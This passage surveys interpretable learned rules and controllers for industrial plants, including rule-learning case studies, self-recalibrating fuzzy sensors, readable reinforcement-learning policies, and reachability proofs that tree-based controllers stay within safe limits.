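Other design choices affect the rules in ways a reader of the tree would not see. The designer can give cheap variables more weight, which makes the program more likely to test them near the top. A variable's place in the tree may therefore reflect fuel prices as well as evidence. If a sample lacks a reading, the program may fill the gap with an average or a randomly chosen value. To save memory, it may discard the oldest samples or keep only those that showed an improvement. Keeping only the improvements would remove most examples of what goes wrong.

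Leech and Dean include two optional stages at which a person can review changes. They say designers should add them if the system is critical or slow to respond, to prevent "a catastrophic system change". The system would print or display the proposed changes, and the operator would decide whether to allow them. This is a weaker check than the one the pellet rules went through, where process engineers examined the rules themselves. An operator who sees a proposal to go from 165 °C to 171 °C can judge whether that step is safe, but cannot tell from it what the new tree will recommend later.

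### Other plants and the size of their rule sets

Langley and Simon collected several other cases from industry. The table gives the results they report.

| Company and task | Learned rules | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| R. R. Donnelley, printing | A small set, posted on the plant floor | Banding incidents fell from 384 in 1990 to 135 in 1991 and 66 in 1992 |
| British Petroleum, configuring vessels that separate gas from crude oil | About 2,500 rules in 25 sets, from 1,600 cases | Ten minutes for a task that had taken experts over a day |
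| Hartford Steam Boiler, diagnosing electrical transformers | 27 sets of rules | Agreement with an expert in all but 4 of 859 test cases |
| Enichem, diagnosing motor pumps | Rules from 209 examples that an expert labelled | More accurate than the earlier hand-written rules, and less idle time |

Donnelley used rotogravure presses, which press paper against an engraved cylinder coated in ink. Grooves sometimes develop on the cylinder and print as bands, which forces the plant to stop the run. The learned rules specified how to set the ink's viscosity and other factors, and technicians could apply them using only a sheet of paper. Collecting the data was harder, because technicians didn't want to spend time recording measurements from a press that was working well. A learning algorithm needs those measurements to find what distinguishes the failures.

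British Petroleum's system, at the other extreme, has 2,500 rules, which would take about 42 hours to read at one minute per rule. By the end, few readers would remember how the early rules affect the later ones. The system therefore fails Lipton's test that a person should be able to take in the entire model at once. Dividing the rules into sets of 100 on average helps, because an engineer can check one set against a narrow question. But some sets use the answers of others as conditions, so checking each set separately doesn't show that they work together. The company ran the system as 14,000 lines of Fortran, so an auditor would also have to check that the code matched the rules.

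The amount of data behind each rule is also uncertain. Even if all 1,600 cases were used for every one of the 25 sets, each rule was based on only 16 cases on average. If each case was used for only one set, there were fewer cases than rules.

A rule set that nobody can read in full may still be useful to an auditor. A program can list the rules that fired for one vessel, and an engineer can check those few. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments on long rule lists suggest that a solver can also search thousands of rules for a violation of a stated property. But without reading the whole set, people may miss a hazard that nobody had thought to specify.

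The 99.5% agreement reported for transformers measures how well the rules copied an expert's judgement of chemical traces in the transformer oil. A comparison with what engineers found when they opened the transformers would be more informative. Langley and Simon also don't say how many of the 859 cases involved a fault, or whether the four disagreements were missed faults or false alarms. An auditor would welcome the system's rules for checking whether the data are valid before other rules make a diagnosis, because these checks could catch some of the bad readings that a correct rule would otherwise act on.

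### Before and after, without controls

Most of these cases are before-and-after reports. Banding at Donnelley fell 83% in two years, and the second drop came as the printing teams grew to accept the rules, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Still, the company started the project because banding had become a serious problem, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones anyway. The figures count incidents and don't adjust for how much the plant printed. Asking technicians to watch ink and humidity more closely may also have helped, regardless of the rules' content. Posting the rules at half of the presses and comparing the two groups would have separated these effects.

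Enichem offers a somewhat better comparison because its developers tested the learned rules against rules they had earlier written by hand with an expert. But the reduction in idle time is again a before-and-after observation.

Langley and Simon set out to review successes, and some of their shorter examples come from personal communications with companies that sold rule-learning software. A plant that tried learned rules and gave up would rarely have written about it. The review therefore shows that learned rules can work in a factory, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

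Even where the gains are real, the use of rules may explain little of them. Langley and Simon thought that much of the success came from formulating the problem well and choosing good measurements, and that neural networks or stored cases might have done about as well. Rules had a more practical advantage in these plants, because Westinghouse's engineers could review them and Donnelley's technicians could follow them without a computer.

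### When the plant changes

Keeping rules up to date is expensive. Langley and Simon put maintenance at about half the lifetime cost of an expert system, a program that applies rules of this kind. In 1956 Westinghouse was using programs to design motors, generators and transformers, but it gave them up after a few years because engineers had to revise them by hand. Learning new rules from new data looks like the obvious remedy.

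Relearning from new examples may not be enough. After the emulsion changed at the Jesenice steel works, the Slovenian plant described earlier, its decision tree needed new input attributes as well as new examples. A loop like Leech and Dean's would have detected the failed predictions, which is useful, but it would have kept learning trees from the old attributes. Following their advice to include every variable that might matter reduces this risk, but only for variables that the plant already measures.

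New rules can also fail to cover a class of failure that the old rules could identify. Reifman and Lee (1992), in *Comparison of Two Inductive Learning Methods*, learned rules from 43 fuel failures that occurred between 1986 and 1990 at the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, an American research reactor. The failures fell into eight classes, such as a breach in the weld of a metal fuel element. One class had a single example and another had two. Reifman and Lee point out that rules learned from data cannot identify a class of failure that the data don't contain. If a system that discards its oldest samples dropped that single example, its next rules could not identify that class, and nothing in them would show that it was missing.

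They also note that different learning methods generally produce different rules from the same examples. An engineer who switches software for a routine update may therefore get unfamiliar rules even if the plant hasn't changed.

### Rules centred on real data points

Some systems change their rules in smaller steps, reading by reading. They have mostly served as inferential sensors, programs that estimate something a plant can't easily measure, such as a product's chemical composition, from easier measurements, such as temperatures and flows. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Dow Chemical began developing inferential sensors based on evolved equations in 1997, partly because neural networks performed poorly outside the range of their training data and needed frequent retraining. *Successful Industrial Application of Robust Inferential Sensors for NOx Emissions Monitoring*,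 by Stefanov, Kordon and colleagues, describes the use of these sensors to track nitrogen oxide emissions at Dow's power plants.

Industrial processes drift, so a sensor with a fixed formula gradually loses accuracy. In *Evolving Fuzzy Inferential Sensors for Process Industry*, Angelov, Kordon and Zhou (2008) proposed a sensor that recalibrates itself as data arrive. Angelov and Kordon developed the idea further in *Adaptive Inferential Sensors Based on Evolving Fuzzy Models*, aiming to cut maintenance while keeping the sensors accurate and readable. The 2008 tests used Dow's data on four chemical property estimation problems, and later versions of the sensor predicted product properties at the company's site in Freeport, Texas.

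In sensors of this family, each rule has a centre, usually a real operating point from the plant's records, and a simple formula that applies near it. A rule might say that if the temperature is close to 160 °C and the pressure is close to 8 bar, impurity follows a linear formula. Closeness falls off along a bell curve with distance from the centre. The sensor averages the results of all the formulas, weighting each by how close the current reading is to that rule's centre. The centres work like prototypes, since an engineer can look up the run behind each one.

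In a common version of the method, the program compares how densely earlier readings surround a new reading with how densely they surround the existing centres. If the new reading lies in a denser region, it becomes the centre of a new rule, unless it is very near an old centre, in which case it replaces that centre. Otherwise the program only adjusts the coefficients of the formulas. A reading that doesn't fit may come from a faulty instrument or from a real change in the process. The program therefore waits for similar readings before adding a rule, which guards against instrument faults but delays the response to real changes.

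When a rule set changes, an earlier audit goes out of date, even for the rules that stay the same. For example, a simplified sensor might estimate impurity from temperature alone, using two rules that each give a constant. One is centred on 160 °C and gives 2%, and the other is centred on 200 °C and gives 6%. At 180 °C the two count equally, so the estimate is 4%. If the plant holds back any batch above 5%, an auditor would find that a batch at 180 °C passes.

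Then a new rule forms at 190 °C, with 8% impurity. If all three bell curves have a width (standard deviation) of 20 °C, the weights at 180 °C are 0.61 for each old rule and 0.88 for the new one, so the estimate becomes

(0.61 × 2 + 0.61 × 6 + 0.88 × 8) / (0.61 + 0.61 + 0.88) ≈ 5.7%

and the plant holds the batch back. Neither of the rules that the auditor read has changed, but the decision at 180 °C has.

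Some regulators have formal procedures for changing a system after approval, but a plant can do much to control changes itself. It can save every version of the learned rules so that someone investigating a bad batch can reconstruct the sensor's estimate. It can also let the sensor learn in the background and have people approve each new version before it takes effect, though this loses some of the maintenance savings that motivated the design.

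An audit can also look for properties that hold for every possible version of the sensor. If each rule gives a constant between 0% and 10%, their weighted average also lies in that range, however many rules the sensor adds. Linear formulas break this guarantee because they can give absurd values far from their centres, but limiting the final estimate to that range restores it. The guarantee only limits how wrong the estimate can be.

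### Readable policies from recorded plant data

A policy chooses control actions, and one way to learn a readable policy is to copy an operator. Langley and Simon describe a 1992 project in which researchers recorded a pilot's actions and instrument readings on a flight simulator, then learned separate decision trees for tasks such as taking off, turning and landing. The learned rules flew the simulated aircraft as accurately as the pilot. But such recordings contain few examples of situations the operator avoided, and nothing in the method makes the policy better than the operator.

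Reinforcement learning gives a numerical reward for good results and searches for the policy that collects the most. It usually tries out actions on the real system, which nobody would allow on a power plant. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, therefore learn only from recorded data. They had in mind wind and gas turbines, where controllers designed by experts handle the fast, low-level control and guarantee stability, and a learned policy would work at a higher level.

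Their method first trains a neural network on the records to predict how the plant's state changes after each action. It then scores candidate policies by running them in this learned model. A policy's score from a given starting state is

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + … + *γ*ᵀ⁻¹*r*ᴛ

where *r*ₖ is the reward at step *k*, *T* is the number of steps, and *γ*, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. The neural network is needed only for training. The policy that would run on the plant is a short equation.

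The program finds the equation using genetic programming. It starts with random equations, then for up to a thousand generations it keeps the ones that score well, swaps parts between them, and makes small changes to their constants. It also measures each equation's complexity, counting 1 point for each variable, constant, addition or multiplication, 2 for each division and 5 for each "if". It returns the best equation found at each level of complexity, and an engineer can choose among them.

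Some of the equations are very simple. In one standard test, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The program found a policy with a complexity of 1, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving. A neural network trained for the same task reached the top in fewer steps, but it would score 1,581 on this scale.

The equations are harder to read on a more difficult test, which simulates industrial plant difficulties such as delays, noise and hidden variables. There the policy could use six readings from each of 30 past time steps. An equation might use the value of "shift", one of the three control variables, from three steps earlier, after subtracting 49.45 and dividing by 29.22. A reader has to undo this scaling to recover the actual setting. Even so, equations with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed the neural network policy when both ran on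 the simulator itself. The network had done better in the learned model, apparently by exploiting the model's errors.

The same approach can produce fuzzy rules, but by default every rule mentions every input, which makes the rules unreadable on a plant with hundreds of sensors. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2018) compares two remedies. One ranks the inputs by relevance, then tunes a fixed set of rules. The other evolves the rules and the choice of inputs together. On the simulated industrial problem, the evolved rules were simpler and worked slightly better. On a pole-balancing problem with only four inputs, all of them needed, the tuned rules usually performed better in the learned model. Both papers tested their rules only in simulation, not on a real turbine.

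### A cart and a pole

*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) compares eight methods of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright and the cart near its target. Two of the methods are classics of control engineering. A PID controller responds to the current error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. In a 2002 survey, 97% of regulatory controllers in the refining, chemical and paper industries had this structure. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) computes a weighted sum of the state variables, with weights derived from a linear model of the system. The table shows penalties, so lower values are better.

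| Controller | Readable | In the learned model | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned fuzzy rules | Yes | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Short equations | Yes | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Evolved fuzzy rules | Yes | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Neural network policy | No | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| LQR | Yes | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID | Yes | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Search for the best actions at each step | No | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Neural network that rates actions | No | 2.71 | 5.4 |

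Readability did not reduce performance here, but balancing a pole is an easy problem with four inputs. The action search was by far the best in the learned model and second worst in the simulator, which shows how misleading a learned model can be. The two classical controllers, which are also readable, came within about 13% of the best result, and an engineer might reasonably prefer one of them given industry's experience with them. One of the learned equations resembled the LQR controller, weighting the pole's angle 3.5 times as heavily as its angular velocity, against 3.8 times for LQR. An engineer who can make such comparisons has some reason to trust the new equation.

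The comparison took place entirely in simulation. Only the equation method also ran on a physical cart, with cheap, noisy sensors. A person drove the cart with a game pad to produce about 17,000 samples, and the method learned this policy from them:

action = 25*θ*ₜ − *θ*ₜ₋₉ / (0.65 + *θ̇*ₜ₋₈) + *ρ*ₜ₋₇ + *ρ̇*ₜ₋₁

*θ* is the pole's angle, *ρ* is the cart's position, a dot marks a velocity, and the subscripts give the number of time steps before the present. The first equation Hein and colleagues tried balanced the pole. They give no score for it and did not run the other seven methods on the hardware. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on a real machine, but not that it works better than a PID controller.

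A reader can also find flaws in the equation. Its second term divides by 0.65 plus an earlier angular velocity. If the angle nine steps back was 0.1 and the velocity eight steps back was −0.64, this term contributes −10. At a velocity of −0.66 it contributes +10, and at −0.65 the formula is undefined. Velocity here means the change in angle over one time step, so a nearly upright pole probably never moves that fast, but a glitch in the angle sensor could produce such a reading. An engineer can spot this in a minute and limit the term. The same flaw in a neural network with thousands of weights could go unnoticed until the cart lurched. Proving that the cart never reaches such a state without the limit would require a model of the cart, the pole and the sensors, in addition to the equation.

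## Proving that a tree-based controller stays within safe limits

Each action changes the controller's next input, so a safety proof has to follow the policy and the plant together. The plant can reach a dangerous state even if every rule in the policy is correct. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The rule "brake if an obstacle is close" gives the best available action, but the car still crashes because of an action taken several steps earlier, when nothing looked wrong. Small errors can also build up, and according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), a policy can be robust at every step and still break a safety limit after many of them.

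Some requirements concern only the policy. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes a decision tree that controls heating and cooling in a building. A program works out which inputs lead to each leaf and compares the leaf's temperature setting with the requirement. If a leaf fails, the developers edit the tree to correct it. This check covers every input, like the earlier proof that the example reactor never continues above 200 °C. For another requirement, the developers used random simulations, which give a probability that the requirement is met instead of a proof.

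A proof about policy and plant together starts from a safe set, which is the set of states that the engineers accept, such as tank levels from 3 to 6. The reachable set is every state the plant can get into from given starting states under the policy. The horizon is the number of steps the proof has to cover. The policy is safe up to the horizon if the reachable set stays inside the safe set at every step. (Some tasks require the plant to reach a goal within the horizon instead.)

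### A tank with one threshold

Suppose a controller reads the level of a tank once a minute. If the level is above 5, the controller lowers it by 1. Otherwise, it raises it by 0.5. The level starts somewhere between 4.8 and 5.2 and has to stay between 3 and 6. Reachability analysis covers every possible starting level by calculating with whole intervals, while simulations can only test individual levels, such as 4.8 and 4.9, and leave out those in between.

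The starting interval spans the threshold of 5, so its levels don't all lead to the same action. The analysis therefore splits the interval there and moves each piece separately.

| Minute | Reachable levels | Action | Levels one minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 to 5 | Fill | 5.3 to 5.5 |
| 0 | Over 5, up to 5.2 | Drain | Over 4, up to 4.2 |
| 1 | 5.3 to 5.5 | Drain | 4.3 to 4.5 |
| 1 | Over 4, up to 4.2 | Fill | Over 4.5, up to 4.7 |
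| 2 | 4.3 to 4.7 | Fill | 4.8 to 5.2 |

Every level in the table is between 4 and 5.5, so the tank is safe for three minutes. After three minutes, the reachable levels are the same as the starting levels, so the following minutes can only repeat the table. Researchers call this a fixed point, and it proves that the tank is safe forever.

With several inputs, the intervals become boxes, which have one interval per variable. Each step of the analysis then goes as follows:

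1. Cut every box along the tree's thresholds until each piece lies within one leaf.
2. Apply that leaf's action to the piece, using the model of the plant.
3. Enclose the result in a new box, which may be slightly too big but must never be too small.
4. Compare the new boxes with the safe set, and repeat.

Trees suit this method because each test compares one variable with a constant, so it splits a box exactly into two smaller boxes. In the third step, programs compute a larger set certain to contain the next reachable set, because computing that set exactly is generally intractable if the plant is nonlinear, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains for neural-network controllers.

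One way to verify the controller is to write all the steps as one logical formula and use a solver to check whether any starting state leads outside the safe limits. Another is to compute an enclosure of the reachable states a few steps at a time. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares the two approaches. The stepwise approach is often more tractable, but any overestimate in one enclosure carries over into the next.

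### Too many pieces

At each step, a piece can break into as many parts as the tree has leaves, so a tree with *ℓ* leaves may produce *ℓ*ᵏ pieces after *k* steps, as Schilling, Lukina and colleagues note in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023). Ten leaves and 20 steps could give 10²⁰ pieces. The tank never had more than two, because after the first cut each piece fell entirely on one side of the threshold. In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, the main difficulty is how often the reachable set lies across a boundary. The size of the tree is a poor guide to this difficulty, since several leaves may share an action and the plant may never reach others.

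Verification takes more computation as the number of variables grows. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) reports that this growth is only polynomial in many set propagation methods, but exponential in methods based on simulation. The tree's cuts add further work. Engineers also often divide the starting states into narrower boxes to get tighter results, and the number of boxes rises quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 10 boxes for the tank, 10,000 for a cart and pole with four variables, and a million for a drone with six.

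A verifier can save work by grouping states according to which of a few chosen conditions they satisfy, then tracking the groups instead of individual states. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* does this for policies that combine the outputs of many trees.

Schilling and colleagues proved that without a time limit, the general problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every tree. This holds even for plants as simple as the tank, where each action just adds a fixed amount. They proved this by using such a plant to simulate a computer program. Two variables serve as counters, and a third holds the current line of the program. The tree tests the third variable to find the line, and the leaf adds or subtracts 1 as the line requires. Predicting whether this plant ever reaches its goal would then mean predicting whether an arbitrary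 program ever stops, which is impossible in general. With a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

These results concern the worst case. The tank's table took five lines.

### What a failed proof means

Boxes also don't capture relationships between variables. Suppose a pump moves water back and forth between two tanks that always hold 10 units in total. If the first tank holds between 4 and 6, so does the second, and the smallest box around these states also includes the state in which both hold 6, for a total of 12. If the floor can bear at most 11 units, the analysis will report a possible violation, even though none can occur.

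A zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions along which a point may move a limited distance either way, can preserve a link between variables. For two tanks whose contents always total 10, the centre is 5 and 5, and the only direction adds to one tank what it takes from the other. If the plant's equations are linear, they map a zonotope exactly onto another zonotope. The tree's thresholds, however, can cut a zonotope into pieces that are not zonotopes, because a zonotope must be symmetric about its centre. For example, a threshold that cuts a diamond down the middle leaves two triangles, and the program has to wrap each one in a larger zonotope. Boxes are therefore better when the tree makes many cuts, and zonotopes are better when the plant's variables are strongly linked.

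Slightly overestimating the range of possible levels can cause a false alarm. Suppose the single tank starts between 4.3 and 4.5, and its lower limit is 4.2. Its level rises to between 4.8 and 5, then to between 5.3 and 5.5, then returns to the starting range, so it is safe. But if the program computes the range after the first step as 4.8 to 5.01, it applies the action "drain" to the levels above 5, which lowers them to just over 4. The program then has to report a violation, even though the tank can't reach those levels.

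The boxes contain every state that the modelled plant can reach, so a "safe" verdict is a proof. An "unsafe" verdict may only mean that the boxes were too big. In that case, an engineer can divide the starting states and try again, or look for a real failure by running simulations from the suspicious region, which researchers call falsification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe falsification as effective at finding bugs but weaker than verification, because an unsuccessful search doesn't show that no failure exists.

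A "safe" verdict is reliable only if the model still matches the plant. If maintenance staff replace the tank's pump with one that adds 1.2 per minute, a level of 4.9 rises to 6.1 in a minute, which is over the limit. The same problem arose at the Slovenian steel works, where the plant changed and the tree was not updated.

A proof can allow for errors that the engineers have thought of. Suppose the gauge may be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. The tank may then still fill at a true level of 5.5, which takes it to 6, or drain from just above 4.5, which takes it to just above 3.5. Every level that can follow is between 3.5 and 6, so the tank is still safe. A larger error could take the level over 6. An auditor can therefore look in the maintenance records to see whether anyone has checked that the gauge is accurate to within 0.5, a check that the level transmitter at Texas City would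 have failed.

### Using failed proofs to retrain a tree

A policy that fails its safety proof may be unsafe or only unproven. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses such failures to choose where further training starts. The program runs a reachability analysis on a tree produced by reinforcement learning. If a piece of the reachable set leaves the safe set, the program traces it back through the actions that led there, to a region where there may still be time to avoid the problem. Training then continues, with half of the practice runs starting in such regions and half from the usual starting states. After each round, the program verifies the new tree and keeps it only if it meets a set standard, which for the cart and pole is at least as many verified steps as before.

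König and colleagues also ran the same loop starting every practice run from the usual states, to show how much the traced-back regions contribute. They used two standard simulations. In CartPole, the pole has to stay within about 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 200 steps. In MountainCarContinuous, the underpowered car has to get up the hill within 200 steps from any starting position, so "safe" there means reaching a goal. In the table, "at least" marks averages that include runs where the verifier ran out of memory.

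| | VESPA | Same loop, usual starts only |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean verified steps before retraining | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| After two rounds | At least 85.1 | At least 74.5 |
| At the end | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| Runs that ended with memory full | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mean steps balanced in simulation (starting from 496 of 500) | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs that ended with a full proof | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

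On CartPole, the loop without the special starting regions achieved most of the gain. VESPA took two rounds instead of ten, and its final advantage may be larger than it appears in the table, since the memory limit stopped more of its runs. But no run produced a proof for all 200 steps. At CartPole's usual rate of 50 steps a second, 92.7 steps is under two seconds of balancing. Over a full ten seconds, the retrained trees dropped the pole earlier on average than the originals. König and colleagues suspect that this happened because the practice runs ended at step 200, so training did not favor keeping the pole in a good position for later steps.

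The starting average of 63.8 also comes from a selected group of training runs. König and colleagues left out 13 runs because the verifier ran out of memory before finding any violation in the resulting trees. Excluding them makes sense for a method that needs violations, but it means that 63.8 is not typical of trees trained this way.

The MountainCar result is more impressive in absolute terms. None of the 12 original trees was safe, and on average the program could prove success for only 55.7% of the starting positions. VESPA's advantage over the simpler loop is less certain. Both methods succeeded in 42 of the 60 pairs of runs, VESPA alone in 11 and the simpler loop alone in 4. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. The runs are also not fully independent, because they all started from six distinct policies.

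König and colleagues measured how much their enclosures overestimate the reachable states. On MountainCar, they ran simulations from 2,737 small starting regions without a proof and found a real failure in 2,698 of them, so false alarms were rare. On CartPole, however, they divided the problematic part of the starting box into 16 and repeated the analysis. In 16 of 21 cases, every part got past the step at which the first analysis had failed, so some of the low step counts for CartPole reflect the verifier's imprecision more than the tree's behavior.

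### Good average performance is a poor test

König and colleagues also tried to verify six CartPole policies that had balanced the pole almost perfectly in trial runs, averaging at least 490 out of 500. They could not verify any of them for all 200 steps, and for one the proof covered only 27. Three of the six were trees made with VIPER, a method for copying a neural network into a tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced VIPER, included a CartPole proof that used several approximations and covered ten steps. All six policies pass for ten steps, so a proof that short would not have distinguished them from a safe policy.

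An "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, so König and colleagues looked for real failures and found them in two of the six trees. For 12 of 100 million random starting states, one VIPER tree dropped the pole or left the track within 200 steps. A test of 1,000 random runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

An engineer might reasonably accept one failure in eight million starts, but it is hard to know that the rate is so low. Even a controller that fails once in 10,000 starts has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without a failure. Real starting states also aren't random. If a plant always restarts after a fault in the same awkward position, a failure that is rare in the simulation may happen every time.

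### Changing only the leaves that fail

Retraining can alter any part of a tree, so it may create new failures while removing old ones, and an auditor has to start again. Kresse and colleagues make local changes instead. Their controllers are logic circuits that divide the possible states into boxes and give one action for each box, much as a tree's leaves do. When the reachability analysis fails, their program looks for a different action in the box where the failure starts. If no action helps there, as with the speeding car, the program goes back a step and looks for an action that will keep the plant safe for one step longer. It continues until it finds a repair or runs out of earlier steps. The program leaves the controller unchanged outside the repaired boxes.

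The tank with the stronger pump gives an example of a repair. The controller chooses "fill" at levels up to 5, which makes any level between 4.8 and 5 rise past 6. If it chooses "drain" in that range instead, the level never rises above 6 or falls to 3.8, and the tank is safe again. An auditor can read this change quickly, but showing that it is enough still requires a proof.

Kresse and colleagues proved that their procedure always ends and that any repair it returns is safe under the plant model, but it may end without an answer. They repaired controllers for three simulated tasks, including docking and driving a car.

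### Between one reading and the next

VESPA checks the state only when the controller acts. Suppose the tank's drain valve opens late, so the level rises from 5.5 to 6.2 before falling to 4.5 by the end of the minute. The tank overflows, but VESPA misses it because the readings at the start and end of the minute are both within the limits.

Schilling and colleagues were the first to verify decision trees in continuous time. Their program describes a set of states by a polynomial in time plus a margin of error (a Taylor model), which bounds the states throughout the interval between two actions as well as at its end. If the set crosses one of the tree's thresholds, the program has to replace it with a box before splitting it, and this replacement causes most of the overestimate in the computed set.

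Their hardest test was a simulated drone with six variables, which had to stay in a corridor and reach a goal. The policy was a tree with 177 nodes, learned from 500 decisions of a neural network. The program proved it safe in 84 seconds according to the results table, or 6.5 minutes according to the text. Other researchers had earlier verified the neural network itself, but had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. Trees are not always easier to verify, because a tree can give opposite actions on either side of a threshold, which can split the reachable set. A neural network of this kind usually keeps the set together because it gives similar actions in similar states.

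For their cart and pole, Schilling and colleagues used a tree with just two tests: if the pole leans left by more than 0.014, or is turning left faster than 0.201, push left; otherwise push right. The program found a fixed point and proved that the tree keeps the pole within 0.06 of vertical forever. (The text gives this limit in degrees, but the equations suggest radians, which would make it about 3.4 degrees.)

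This seems far better than VESPA's 93 steps, but the two proofs cover different things. The fixed point limits only the pole's angle and its rate of turning, not the cart's position, so the pole might stay up while the cart rolls off the end of the track, which König and colleagues count as a failure. Their trees also have up to seven tests on a path, so the reachable sets have many more boundaries to cross. An engineer who needs a proof may well be better off with the two-test tree, but someone would still have to show that the cart stays on the track.

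The same program could not verify a tree for a harder version of the task, in which the pole starts hanging down. Like VESPA, it applies only to plants whose equations are known.

### Trading a little performance for a smaller tree

Some tools first compute a policy with a guarantee, then turn it into a tree. The program dtControl takes a table that lists a safe or optimal action for every state and builds a tree that gives the same actions, so any guarantee for the table also holds for the tree. However, the tree can be large because it has to reproduce every exception in the table.

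Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, allow the tree to be slightly worse than the best policy. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite number of states in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. If *V* is the best achievable chance of success from the starting state and *V*ᴛ is the tree's, the program guarantees that

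|*V*ᴛ − *V*| ≤ *ε*

where the user picks *ε*. The program first removes states in which the choice of action makes little or no difference, and states that the plant will not reach. It learns a tree from the rest, then tries replacing pairs of leaves with a single leaf. A separate program, the model checker Storm, calculates the chance of success for each simplified tree, and dtControl keeps only those within *ε*.

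In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a machine that needs repair without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it downhill instead. A tree that reproduces the optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states cuts this to 21 with no loss. At *ε* = 0.001, a five-node tree is enough, and it sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down.

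Kinská and colleagues tried 12 settings on each of 38 standard models and kept the smallest tree for each model. With no loss allowed, 15 of the trees had at most 15 nodes, which they consider small enough to explain. Thirty did at *ε* = 0.01. Eighteen of those had just one node, probably more because of the models than the method. In a model of processes competing for a shared resource, the earlier version of dtControl built a tree of 171,373 nodes. One node is enough because almost any choice leads to success, which is unlikely to be true in a chemical plant.

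Even a small *ε* can allow a large relative increase in risk. If the best policy fails in 0.5% of runs, *ε* = 0.01 allows a tree that fails in 1.5%, three times as often. For a safety function, an engineer should therefore set *ε* relative to the best policy's failure rate.

The guarantee also applies only from the model's starting state. The tree still gives an action for every state, including states that the program removed because the plant was never supposed to reach them. If a disturbance puts the hillside robot in one of those states, the tree will give an action that nobody chose for it, and someone reading the five nodes would have no way to know that.

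## Prototype classifiers and the verification of their boundaries

An auditor can read a decision tree's thresholds directly. A prototype classifier's boundary is just as definite, but the auditor has to calculate it from the prototypes and the distance measure. If the inputs are plain measurements, such as temperature and pressure, this takes school geometry for two prototypes and a modest amount of computation for thousands.

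### Where the prototypes come from

A nearest-prototype classifier gives each input the class of the closest prototype. The simplest version, nearest neighbour, keeps every training case as a prototype, so an auditor can trace each answer to one real record and check whether its label was right. Until someone finds a bad record, every input closest to it gets its label. Deleting the record changes the answers only for those inputs.

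A second option is to keep only some of the real cases. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) mentions "median" variants of prototype learning, which restrict prototypes to actual data points. Each decision can still be traced to a real record, but the auditor also has to examine how the program chose which records to keep. The cases it left out no longer affect any decision, and they might include the only example of a rare fault.

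The third option is to treat prototypes as points that training can move. Teuvo Kohonen introduced this method, learning vector quantization (LVQ), in 1988. Its most common modern form, generalized LVQ or GLVQ, minimises a cost. For each training case, the program finds the nearest prototype of the correct class, at squared distance *d*⁺, and the nearest prototype of any other class, at squared distance *d*⁻. The case then contributes

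*μ* = (*d*⁺ − *d*⁻) / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻)

to the total. This number lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier gets the case right. With *d*⁺ = 4 and *d*⁻ = 12, for example, *μ* is −0.5. Training lowers the total in small steps, each of which pulls the correct prototype towards the case and pushes the wrong one away. If a step changes the squared distances to 3 and 13, *μ* falls to −0.625. Dividing by the sum keeps training stable, since otherwise the program could keep lowering the cost by pushing wrong prototypes ever further away.

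A prototype that has moved in this way matches no record. It may even describe a state the plant has never been in, because placing a prototype outside its own class's data sometimes improves the boundary. In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) let their prototypes leave the valid range of inputs, which for a reactor could mean a negative pressure. Keeping the prototypes within the range would have reduced accuracy by less than 1%, which seems a small loss for prototypes that people can interpret. An auditor can also list the real runs nearest to each learned prototype, but the classifier doesn't use those runs, so they are only illustrations.

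Designers accept this loss because learned prototypes often work better. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, compared the options on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in which each image is a list of 784 brightness values from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the share of test images that a classifier gets right and would still get right after any change of Euclidean length up to 1.58. For scale, turning two black pixels white is a change of length 1.41.

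| Prototypes | Accuracy | Right despite any change up to 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 96.9% | 47.3% |
| Learned with GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% |
| Learned by maximising the guaranteed distance | 97.3% | 73.0% |

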